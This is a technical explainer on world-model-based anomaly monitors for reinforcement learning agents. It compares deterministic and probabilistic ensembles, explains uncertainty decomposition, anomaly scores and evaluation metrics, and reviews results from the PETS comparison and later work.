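# Deterministic and probabilistic world models for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning agents

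## How a learned model of the environment is used to spot anomalies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots and nuclear fusion. A trained agent works well in conditions that resemble its training. If a sensor drifts, a motor jams or a robot arm picks up a heavier load than usual, the agent keeps issuing actions, and its output may not show that conditions have changed. Engineers can therefore run a second program, called a monitor, beside the agent to detect anomalies and raise an alarm. An anomaly is a departure from normal conditions in the sensors, the actuators, the environment's dynamics or the agent's behaviour.

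One way to build such a monitor is to learn how the environment normally responds to the agent and then look for responses that do not fit. A world model learns to predict the next observation from past observations and the agent's action. The difference between the predicted and observed next observation is the residual. A deterministic predictor outputs a single value, while a probabilistic predictor outputs a probability distribution over the next observation, which includes how uncertain the prediction is. A residual of a given size can be routine in one situation and alarming in another, and a single predicted value is not enough to tell which.

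### The agent's loop and the monitor's loop

At time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $s_t$, and its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, selects an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward and a new observation $s_{t+1}$. The standard formal description of this process is the Markov decision process, which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function $f$ and a distribution of starting states. The transition function takes the current state and action and yields the next state. A world model is an approximation of $f$ learned from recorded steps. This description assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant about the state. A robot with a single camera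 does not meet that assumption, so many world models also use earlier observations or predict in a latent state, a compressed internal code.

Haider and colleagues divide the monitor's work into two stages. Before deployment, the engineers run the trained policy under normal conditions and record what happens. They fit the world model to most of this nominal data and hold the rest back. The held-back part shows how high the anomaly score climbs when nothing is wrong, and the engineers set the alarm threshold from it. During deployment the monitor then goes through the same four operations at every step:

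1. The world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action.
2. The environment carries out the action and the sensors return the real next observation.
3. A scoring function condenses prediction and observation into one number, the anomaly score $S_t$.
4. If $S_t$ reaches the threshold $h$, the monitor raises an alarm.

The score must be causal to be usable while the agent runs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compute it using only information available by step $t+1$. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on clean data, so about 5% of normal steps will trigger an alarm. Alternatives include the highest score on the held-back data, or a threshold from conformal prediction, which bounds the false-alarm rate under stated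 assumptions.

The monitor tests a whole transition, $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so it can catch faults that a check on observations alone may miss. A sensor reading that arrives several steps late can look plausible by itself but is much less plausible as the result of the action just taken. Similarly, when an actuator such as a motor sticks, the log still contains the command that the policy issued, and the fault appears as a movement that does not match that command.

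Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sensory anomalies, which corrupt the observation but leave the environment's dynamics unchanged, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function itself, as a change in gravity would. Either can produce a residual. They also point out that judging one step at a time can miss faults. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes a long run of similar errors. If each one affects the transition only slightly, one-step prediction error is unlikely to reveal the fault. They therefore accumulate scores over many steps and apply the threshold to the running total.

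### Four types of world model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) classifies neural world models by whether a network outputs a value or a distribution, and by whether the model is one network or an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task. The paper uses this classification for planning, but it works equally well for anomaly monitors.

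A single deterministic network learns by minimising the squared error over the $N$ recorded transitions:

$$L_{\text{D}}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert s_{n+1}-f_\theta(s_n,a_n)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the same situation can lead to several outcomes, the output that minimises this loss is their average, which does not show how much they vary.

A single probabilistic network outputs two numbers for each component of the observation, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Together they describe a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. The network learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one component and without a constant term is

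$$L_{\text{P}}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\log\sigma_\theta^2(s_n,a_n)}{2}+\frac{\left(s_{n+1}-\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)\right)^2}{2\,\sigma_\theta^2(s_n,a_n)}\right]$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for each error in the right-hand term but increases the left-hand term. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the two balance when the predicted variance equals the average squared error for that kind of input. The network therefore learns to output a wide distribution where outcomes vary a lot and a narrow one where they vary little, without needing the true variance as a training target.

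If $\sigma^2$ is fixed at 1, the negative log-likelihood reduces to half the squared error. In that sense a deterministic network is a Gaussian predictor with constant spread, but Chua and colleagues warn against using that constant as an uncertainty, since it would be the same regardless of how much data the network was trained on. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) note in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average no predicted distribution scores better than the true one. This property explains the log-likelihood's popularity, because it rewards calibration on data like the training data, though it gives no assurance elsewhere. Predictions are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time.

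An ensemble can consist of deterministic or probabilistic networks. Its members must differ, or there would be nothing to compare. Chua et al. and Haider et al. train each member on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the recorded data. Lakshminarayanan et al. found that this made their networks worse, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. They instead trained every member on the full data and relied on random starting weights and random data ordering to make the members differ. All three works use five members by default.

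| Type | Output | Loss | Noise in the environment | Uncertainty from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic | one value | squared error | no | no |
| Single probabilistic | mean and variance | negative log-likelihood | yes | no |
| Deterministic ensemble | several values | squared error, per member | no | yes |
| Probabilistic ensemble | several means and variances | negative log-likelihood, per member | yes | yes |

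In a test by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues on 20 points scattered around a cubic curve, the spread among deterministic ensemble members gave poorer uncertainty estimates than a variance learned through the negative log-likelihood. Using the spread does have the advantage of requiring no change to the networks. Haider and colleagues compared all four types as monitors and also favour the probabilistic ensemble.

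### Noise in the world and gaps in the data

The last two columns of the table correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, so collecting more can reduce it. A monitor needs to distinguish the two because an alarm every time the robot crosses a familiar, noisy gravel path would be useless, while a surface the robot has never driven on deserves attention even if it is smooth.

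An ensemble of probabilistic networks offers a way to separate the two. Let member $b$ of $B$ members predict mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. If the monitor treats the ensemble as an equal mixture of its members, the total variance of the prediction is the average square of the outcome minus the square of its average:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\left(\sigma_b^2+\mu_b^2\right)-\bar\mu^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\left(\mu_b-\bar\mu\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

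This is the law of total variance, and *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) contains a proof of it for any probability distribution over a model's weights. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If two members predict 0.9 and 1.1, each with variance 0.04, the aleatoric part is 0.04 and the epistemic part is 0.01. If the same members predict 0 and 2 in another situation, again each with variance 0.04, the aleatoric part is still 0.04 but the epistemic part is 1.

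Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested the idea on artificial data with a known answer. Their model was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of an ensemble's finite set of members. They drew 750 points from a curve whose noise varied from place to place, with plenty of data at the borders and in the centre and little in between. Epistemic uncertainty was high where data was scarce, but total uncertainty did not reveal those regions because the noise masked them. In a second test, they used a simulated system in which crossing one boundary sends the agent back to the opposite side. Epistemic uncertainty was highest near that boundary, although data was scarcest in another corner. The dynamics near the boundary are harder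 to learn and need more data, so epistemic uncertainty depends on how difficult the dynamics are as well as how much data there is.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in large networks. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews an experiment in which the two estimates from an ensemble of image classifiers were almost perfectly correlated, and others in which the aleatoric estimate detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic one. Most of this evidence concerns image classification, and the correlation may be weaker for models of robot dynamics. Regression has a related problem. The loss does not constrain a probabilistic network's variance on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and Chua and colleagues observe that the variance takes arbitrary values there.

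*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that widely used methods leave out part of epistemic uncertainty and so underestimate it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty altogether, partly because estimates of how much uncertainty new data could remove may have large errors. For monitoring, it seems sensible to treat the decomposition as algebraically exact but only an approximate guide to the source of the uncertainty. Each system needs its own test of whether a high epistemic term coincides with anomalies.

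### Three families of anomaly score

The simplest anomaly score is the size of the residual, $\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\rVert$, where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction. Any of the four model types can supply this prediction. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that averages the residual over several future steps and does the same for the error in predicted reward. It uses both because observation errors alone would not show whether a change affects the task, and reward errors alone may come late or rarely. Both errors stayed largely flat once the world model was fully trained, and a simple threshold was enough. Mittag and colleagues identify ambiguity as the score's weakness, since a large residual can mean either a fault or a part of the environment that was always hard to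 predict.

Likelihood scores address the ambiguity by taking the negative logarithm of the real observation's probability under the predicted distribution. A related score divides the residual by the predicted standard deviation, which expresses the error in units of normal scatter. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) uses this division and then measures how far the result lies from a set of reference runs recorded in normal operation. However, errors in the predicted spread distort the score. If the network outputs a wide distribution in an unfamiliar situation, the division shrinks the errors that should raise an alarm.

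Scaling the prediction error by spread does not always improve detection. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared several scores on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block, using 700 normal and 5,250 artificially disturbed sequences. The plain prediction error separated the two groups slightly better than a residual scaled by spread (AUROC 0.982 against 0.972, where 1 is perfect). The observations included only the pusher's position and the goal. Scaling probably did not help because the noise differed little between situations, leaving little to correct.

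The remaining family of methods uses disagreement, the spread of predictions across an ensemble's members. It is usually measured as the variance of the members' means, which is the epistemic term in the formula above. The method comes from research on exploration. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), the agent earns a reward for visiting places where the members' predictions differ, and *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) applies the same idea in latent states. Once the agent has collected data in such a place, the predictions converge and the reward fades. A monitor uses high disagreement as a warning instead. Disagreement depends only on the current observation and a proposed action, so the monitor can compute it for several candidate actions before the agent takes one. The same is true of the predicted variance of a single probabilistic network.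 Residuals and likelihoods require the next observation, so they can only be used to detect a problem after it has begun.

Ensemble disagreement can give an earlier signal than the residual, but it misses some anomalies. If a motor fails while the robot is in a pose it has taken thousands of times, every ensemble member receives a familiar input. Their predictions agree, so disagreement stays low even though the residual jumps at that step. Disagreement rises only if the fault later moves the robot into an unfamiliar state, and it may stay low even then. Haider and colleagues suspect that ensemble members often make similar, confident and wrong predictions on anomalous states.

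### Two worked examples

Suppose a robot spends half its time in state A, a smooth floor, and half in state B, a gravel path. The monitor tracks one quantity. The world model's average prediction is correct in both states, and normal noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in A and 1.0 in B. The engineers pool all the normal residuals and choose a threshold that 1% of them exceed. Residuals in A never come near it, so every false alarm occurs in B, at a rate of 2% there. The threshold is therefore about 2.33, the size that a standard Gaussian exceeds 2% of the time in either direction.

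Suppose a fault shifts the quantity by 0.8 in state A. That is 8 standard deviations, far more than normal noise on a smooth floor could produce. But the raw residual is still only about a third of the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm. A probabilistic predictor that has learned both noise levels can detect the fault. The table shows where the alarm begins for each score when its pooled false-alarm rate is 1%.

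| Score | Alarm in A above a residual of | Alarm in B above a residual of | False alarms in A | False alarms in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw residual | 2.33 | 2.33 | practically none | 2% |
| Residual divided by predicted spread | 0.26 | 2.58 | 1% | 1% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.32 | 2.35 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Both probabilistic scores detect the fault easily. They differ because the likelihood includes the logarithm of the spread, which raises the score of every step on gravel, and most false alarms remain in state B. In that state, however, the fault of 0.8 is smaller than the ordinary noise, so no score can reliably detect it from a single step.

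The gain also depends on how accurately the network learns the noise level. If it overestimates the standard deviation in A as 0.5, the pooled threshold for the scaled residual is 2.33 predicted standard deviations, or a raw residual of 1.16 in A, so the detector again misses the fault of 0.8. A poorly calibrated probabilistic predictor can thus lose most of its advantage over a deterministic one.

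In the other example the environment has two outcomes. A ball hits a post and bounces to the left or to the right with equal chance, and the next value is $-1$ or $+1$. A deterministic predictor with output $c$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(-1-c)^2=1+c^2$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. The prediction is a value that never occurs. Every normal bounce leaves a residual of 1. If the ball one day sticks to the post and the next value is 0, the residual is 0, and an impossible event gets the best score that the monitor can give.

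A single Gaussian fails in the same way. Its best fit has mean 0 and variance 1, so its density is highest at 0, exactly where the stuck ball is. Adding ensemble members does not help, because they all converge on the same wrong fit and their disagreement vanishes. A distribution with two parts, half its weight near $-1$ and half near $+1$, solves the problem. If each part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the negative log-likelihood of the stuck ball is about 49 higher than that of a normal bounce, so any reasonable threshold will detect it.

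Chua and colleagues call a Gaussian a reasonable choice only if the randomness has a single peak. Where one Gaussian is too restrictive, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest a mixture density network, which outputs several Gaussians and their weights. Depeweg and colleagues measured how much the wrong noise shape worsens a model's fit. On artificial data that followed a sine curve or a cosine curve with equal chance, their flexible model reached an average test log-likelihood of $-2.04$ (higher is better), against $-2.86$ for a Gaussian process that assumes Gaussian noise. On the system with the boundary that throws the agent back, the figures were 1.18 and $-3.22$. These figures measure fit, not anomaly detection, but a monitor that scores by likelihood uses the same quantity.

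### Why unpredictable and unsafe are different

All these scores measure how far observations depart from the model's predictions, not whether the agent's behavior is harmful. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to cut a corner and scrapes the same shelf on every run. Because the scraping is in the nominal data, the world model predicts it accurately and the residual is close to zero. The monitor therefore does not flag it, and a more accurate model would make the residual even smaller.

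A world model that has learned the physics of driving will predict a vehicle's motion quite well whether it drives towards its destination or towards a pedestrian, even if the training data contains no examples of the latter. Mittag and colleagues point out that an agent can enter unfamiliar combinations of state and action in which each individual transition remains perfectly predictable, so they tested a separate score that measures how far a state and action lie from those that the policy normally produces. *OIL-AD* (2024), a method for finding anomalies in sequences of decisions, similarly distinguishes an anomalous intention, where the agent pursues a different reward, from an unexpected transition, where the environment responds differently. A residual can reveal an unexpected transition, but detecting a changed intention requires some model of how the agent normally behaves, and even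 that would not flag a harmful habit that the agent has had from the start.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents* explicitly assumes that the policy may be unreliable where the world model errs, because both learn from the same data. This assumption is plausible and justifies some caution after an alarm, but it does not support treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that the policy is competent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that errors also arise from a model's structure or from the training process, and such errors can occur on familiar inputs. Haider and colleagues likewise state that their detector guarantees nothing about the agent's performance on familiar data.

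Confusing unfamiliar inputs with wrong predictions can also distort how researchers compare monitors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested monitors on standard machine-learning datasets and found that the monitor best at detecting unfamiliar inputs was not necessarily the best at catching wrong predictions. Very good results on unfamiliar inputs could therefore give a false impression of safety, so the researchers propose judging a monitor by the errors it stops.

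One approach is to train the detector on examples of failure. *FARM* (2026) leaves a trained world model unchanged and trains a small detector to recognise failures from the model's internal state at each planning step. The examples give the detector information about harm, which prediction error cannot provide. However, this approach loses a main advantage of prediction error, which requires only recordings of normal operation. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes both approaches, including a monitor that uses the world model's uncertainty to flag failures and needs no failure examples.

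### Measuring how well a monitor works

Researchers usually test a monitor by introducing a fault at a known moment and labelling every later step as anomalous. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of anomalous steps that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

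This area has a direct interpretation: it is the probability that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives it by rewriting the area as

$$\text{AUROC}=\int f_p(x)\,F_n(x)\,dx$$

where $f_p$ is the density of the anomalous scores and $F_n(x)$ is the share of normal scores below $x$. With normal scores of 1, 2 and 3 and anomalous scores of 2.5 and 4, there are six pairs, the anomalous score is higher in five of them, and the AUROC is about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance. In the example of the bouncing ball, the residual of the stuck ball is lower than that of every normal bounce, which makes the AUROC 0.

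The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises this objection and points to low false-alarm rates, which matter most because anomalies are rare. A robot that takes 20 steps a second takes 72,000 steps an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 720 false alarms an hour, and an operator would soon switch the monitor off. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely at low false-alarm rates, so it is useful to also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold actually in use.

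The choice of normal steps for comparison can also inflate the result. Prediction errors often rise during an episode (one run of the task) even when nothing is wrong. If a fault begins at step 167 of 500 and the researcher compares scores after that step with earlier ones from the same run, the natural rise counts as detection. Mittag and colleagues avoid this with a matched-time AUROC. They run a fault-free copy of each episode from the same random seed and compare the two at the same step, such as step 300 with and without the fault. In earlier work on a simulated lunar lander, this correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely above chance.

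None of these figures accounts for detection delay, the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm after it. If a detector never fires, Mittag and colleagues record the delay as lasting at least until the end of the episode. Averaging the score over recent steps tends to raise the AUROC by separating faults from noise more clearly, but it also delays the alarm. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly a fault causes damage.

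## What each type of model costs in experience: the PETS comparison, 2018

A world model that also estimates its uncertainty has more to learn from the same recorded steps. In 2018 Chua and colleagues compared the four types of model to see which would let a simulated robot master a task with little experience. Their algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), controls a robot and does not detect anomalies, but Haider and colleagues later used the same type of model for detection in their monitor, PEDM.

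### How PETS works

PETS is a model-based reinforcement learning method, so the agent learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. Model-free methods learn a policy from rewards alone and do not predict observations. A PETS run begins with one trial of random actions, and the algorithm trains five probabilistic networks on the recorded transitions. At every step of the next trial, the planner generates many action sequences, uses the networks to predict where each one leads, and shifts its next batch towards the sequences with the highest predicted reward. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence before the planner starts again. After each trial, the algorithm adds the new transitions to the old ones and trains the networks on the enlarged set.

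Each network has its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing $N$ times with replacement from the $N$ recorded transitions. The chance that a given transition never comes up is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N\approx\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

which is why each network sees only about 63% of the distinct transitions. The ensemble as a whole loses almost nothing, because the chance that all five networks miss the same transition is $0.37^5$, or about 0.7%. In a region that the robot has crossed hundreds of times, the gaps hardly matter and the networks agree. In a region that it has visited once, some networks have the visit in their sample and others do not, so their predictions tend to differ.

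A planner needs predictions many steps ahead, but no simple formula describes how a Gaussian spreads as it passes repeatedly through a neural network. PETS therefore simulates the spread with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, it moves each particle to a random next state drawn from the distribution that one network predicts. Chua and colleagues tried two versions of this trajectory sampling. In TS1, a particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole plan. TS∞ is more realistic because each network is one guess at the physics, which does not change between steps. It also separates the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole plan. The spread among particles that share a network reflects noise in the environment, and the differences between the networks' average trajectories reflect limited data.

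On states unlike the training data, the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity, so Chua and colleagues confined it to the range of values it took on the training data. A monitor that divides residuals by the predicted spread would need similar limits, because a variance near zero turns even small residuals into alarms.

### What the comparison measured

The four tasks were swinging up a pole hinged to a cart, reaching for a target with a seven-jointed arm, pushing an object with such an arm, and making a flat two-legged figure called the half-cheetah run. The observations range from 4 numbers for the cart to 17 for the half-cheetah. PETS learned every task within 100 trials or 100,000 steps. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds in every task except the cart, so 100,000 steps are about 17 minutes of simulated time in those tasks. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed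 8 times fewer steps than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two widely used model-free algorithms.

This reduction in experience comes from a complete algorithm, and much of it may be due to planning with a model of any type. To isolate the effect of the model type, Chua and colleagues swapped in the other three types and compared final performance. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except the cart and pole. Single probabilistic networks came a close second, followed closely by deterministic ensembles, and single deterministic networks did worst. The method of carrying uncertainty through the plan made only a small difference. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the action range, probabilistic ensembles also performed better and more consistently than deterministic networks.

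The experiment supports the conclusion that a model with some form of uncertainty led to a better controller than one without, after the same training. The ranking does not show how many steps each type needs to reach a given reward, because the learning curves compare whole algorithms. The curves also plot the highest reward so far in each run, so they cannot fall when a controller gets worse.

The usual explanation is that a flexible deterministic network overfits in the first few trials, when data is scarce. It can fit a small data set almost perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere, and its predictions include no estimate of uncertainty. The planner searches for high predicted rewards, so it readily finds actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. This is known as model exploitation. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues,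 2026) still gives early overfitting as the reason researchers generally prefer models with uncertainty. A monitor has no planner that steers toward the model's errors, so a model that improves control may not improve detection.

### What later tests found

In PETS a better model also collects better data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* by training all their models on fixed recordings. Each of five simulated tasks had 500 episodes, from about one hour of data for a cart and pole to five hours for a humanoid. With a loss on one-step predictions, probabilistic ensembles planned better than deterministic ones, as in the PETS comparison. But deterministic networks did as well as the probabilistic ensembles or better when trained on a multi-step loss, which feeds each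 prediction back into the model and penalises the error that builds up. A loss horizon of three to five steps worked best.

The probabilistic models gained more from additional ensemble members than the deterministic ones did. They failed at one task, catching a ball in a cup, unless the researchers added noise to the inputs during training. Neither type could control the humanoid. The planner found actions that the model predicted would let the humanoid float in midair.

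Lutter and colleagues also point out that most of these experiments use deterministic simulators, which contain no aleatoric uncertainty. The variance output must therefore serve another purpose, such as letting a network of limited size make precise predictions in some states and vague ones in others. On a real robot with noisy sensors, the variance output can also model actual noise, so simulator results may understate its value.

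Other comparisons also found that the benefit depends on how the model predicts. *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured prediction error directly. Its one-step models ranked in the same order as in the PETS comparison, but among models that predict whole trajectories, ensembles still helped and a probabilistic output brought no significant improvement. In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021), a single deterministic model controlled a simulated four-legged robot about as well as a PETS-style ensemble did, and the ensemble had a small advantage on a small humanoid. The deterministic model was again trained with a multi-step loss and the ensemble with a one-step likelihood.

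*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) offers a different explanation for the success of probabilistic ensembles. It compared all four types of model on a simulated humanoid, using seven networks in each ensemble and an algorithm that trains a policy on simulated transitions from the world model. The probabilistic ensemble led to much better performance, although its mean squared prediction error was similar to that of a single deterministic network. Its varied predictions had made the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward, smoother, so small errors in a predicted state caused smaller errors in the estimated reward.

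To test this explanation, the researchers kept a single deterministic network and smoothed the value function directly, by penalising large changes in value under small, deliberately unfavourable changes in the state. On five tasks the result matched or exceeded the probabilistic ensemble. On the humanoid it reached the same final performance with about 60% of the environment steps. For a monitor, however, smoothing the value function does not improve the residual. A single network also lacks the ensemble's disagreement signal, which a monitor may need and whose loss the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

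Work from 2026 is more favourable to probabilistic ensembles. In *Precision at Speed*, Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained a PETS-type ensemble to control a hydraulic excavator. In a simulator learned from machine data, a method with a deterministic ensemble needed more than 100 episodes to reach the performance that theirs reached in 20. Their ensemble also had a lower one-step squared error than models trained to minimise that error. Canales and colleagues hypothesise that the advantage comes from the probabilistic ensemble, but their method also smooths the control commands and plans at every step instead of training a policy, so the cause is not settled. The comparison used three random seeds per method.

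Ensembles have also spread to models that predict in latent states. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) reports that giving such a model several prediction heads, each a separate small network for the dynamics, can significantly improve sample efficiency. Frauenknecht and colleagues show on a simple random walk that the trajectory sampling method TS1 greatly overstates the system's randomness, because every switch between networks mixes uncertainty about the dynamics into the predicted noise. A monitor that compares reality with a prediction many steps ahead could have the same problem. Frauenknecht and colleagues propose an alternative, Infoprop, which treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution and merges them. It ends a simulated trajectory when the model becomes too uncertain or too much error has accumulated.

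### Why a variance needs more data than a mean

None of these experiments directly measures the price of the variance output, but elementary statistics gives an idea of it. Suppose a robot has passed near one state $n=50$ times, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average outcome estimates the mean with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 0.14\,\sigma$$

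For the sample variance $s^2$, the quantity $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, whose variance is $2(n-1)$. The standard error of $s^2$ is therefore

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}=\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{49}}\approx 0.20\,\sigma^2$$

Fifty samples give the mean to within about 14% of a standard deviation and the variance to within about 20% of its value. Reducing the error in the variance to 14% takes about 100 samples.

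Errors in the predicted variance affect a monitor much more than errors in the predicted mean. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds 2.58 predicted standard deviations, which produces 1% false alarms if both estimates are exact. A mean that is off by 0.14 standard deviations raises the rate to only 1.07%. A variance that is 20% too low raises it to 2.1%, and one that is 20% too high lowers it to 0.5% but makes faults harder to detect. Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects an error only if it is the same in every state.

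Neural networks make the problem harder. The variance output is trained on residuals around the network's own predicted mean. If that mean is off by $b$, the average squared residual is $\sigma^2+b^2$, so the variance estimate is too high until the mean is accurate. Overfitting causes the opposite error, because a network that has fitted the noise in its training data leaves residuals that are too small and so underestimates the variance. Estimating the variance also takes more data when the noise has frequent extreme values. If the noise's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 9 instead of the Gaussian's 3, the error in the variance from 50 samples doubles to about 40%.

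Estimating a single variance for all states requires less data. With 100 states and 50 samples in each, the pooled estimate has 4,900 degrees of freedom and a standard error of about 2%. However, it ignores differences between states. For the robot on the smooth floor and the gravel path, the pooled standard deviation is 0.71, about seven times too large for the floor. A probabilistic network is a compromise, because similar states share the same weights and so contribute to each other's estimates. A fixed variance may be good enough for planning. Lutter and colleagues cite earlier work in which it performed as well as one that depended on the state. Errors in the variance matter more for a monitor, because the variance sets its alarm threshold in each state.

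### How the Gaussian loss can neglect difficult states

More data does not help if the model does not learn from part of it. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a probabilistic network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and a small constant noise of 0.01. Using negative log-likelihood as the loss, the network had not learned part of the curve after 10 million updates. With squared error, it fitted the whole curve in about 100,000 updates.

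The cause lies in the gradient, which determines how strongly each data point changes the network. For the predicted mean, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood at one point is

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the observed value. Early in training the network fits some parts of the curve better than others. Where it fits badly, the loss favours a large predicted variance to match the large errors. Dividing by that variance then weakens the influence of exactly the points that the network has yet to learn. Where it fits well, the variance shrinks and the influence grows. The imbalance reinforces itself, and in the sine example the poorly fitted points ended up with about a hundredth of the influence that equal weighting would have given them.

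Seitzer and colleagues propose a loss called β-NLL, which multiplies each point's ordinary loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. This changes the divisor from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary likelihood loss, while $\beta=1$ trains the mean as squared error would, though the network still learns a variance. The table shows the size of the gradient for two points whose predicted spread matches their error.

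| Loss | Gradient for the mean | Well-fitted point (error 0.01) | Poorly fitted point (error 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | error divided by variance | 100 | 3.3 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | error divided by standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | error | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The problem also appears in world models. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict how an object moves in response to an agent's actions, in a simple one-dimensional task and with a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. In the one-dimensional task, the root mean squared error on test data was 0.0192 with the ordinary likelihood, 0.0068 with the squared error and 0.0064 with β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$. For the robot arm, the errors were 0.00163, 0.00103 and 0.00096. A probabilistic predictor can be much less accurate than a deterministic one trained on the same experience, and changing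 the loss can remove the difference.

The researchers found that the neglected points in the one-dimensional task were the physical interactions, the most important transitions to model correctly. The network had predicted high noise for these transitions, although they were only difficult to model. This would be a serious defect in a monitor, because a large predicted variance at each contact would make large residuals look normal just where a fault may do damage.

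Down-weighting can also help. Canales and colleagues attribute their excavator model's efficiency partly to it, because it reduces the influence of noisy transitions. Its effect depends on whether the errors come from real noise or from dynamics that the network has not learned yet, and early in training the loss cannot be used to distinguish them. Seitzer and colleagues therefore say that the choice of $\beta$ depends on the task, with 0.5 as a good starting value.

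### An ensemble costs computation, not experience

All five networks train on the same recordings, so the robot does not have to take any additional steps. Bootstrap sampling leaves each network with fewer distinct transitions, but Lutter and colleagues, like Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, avoid this loss by training every network on the full dataset.

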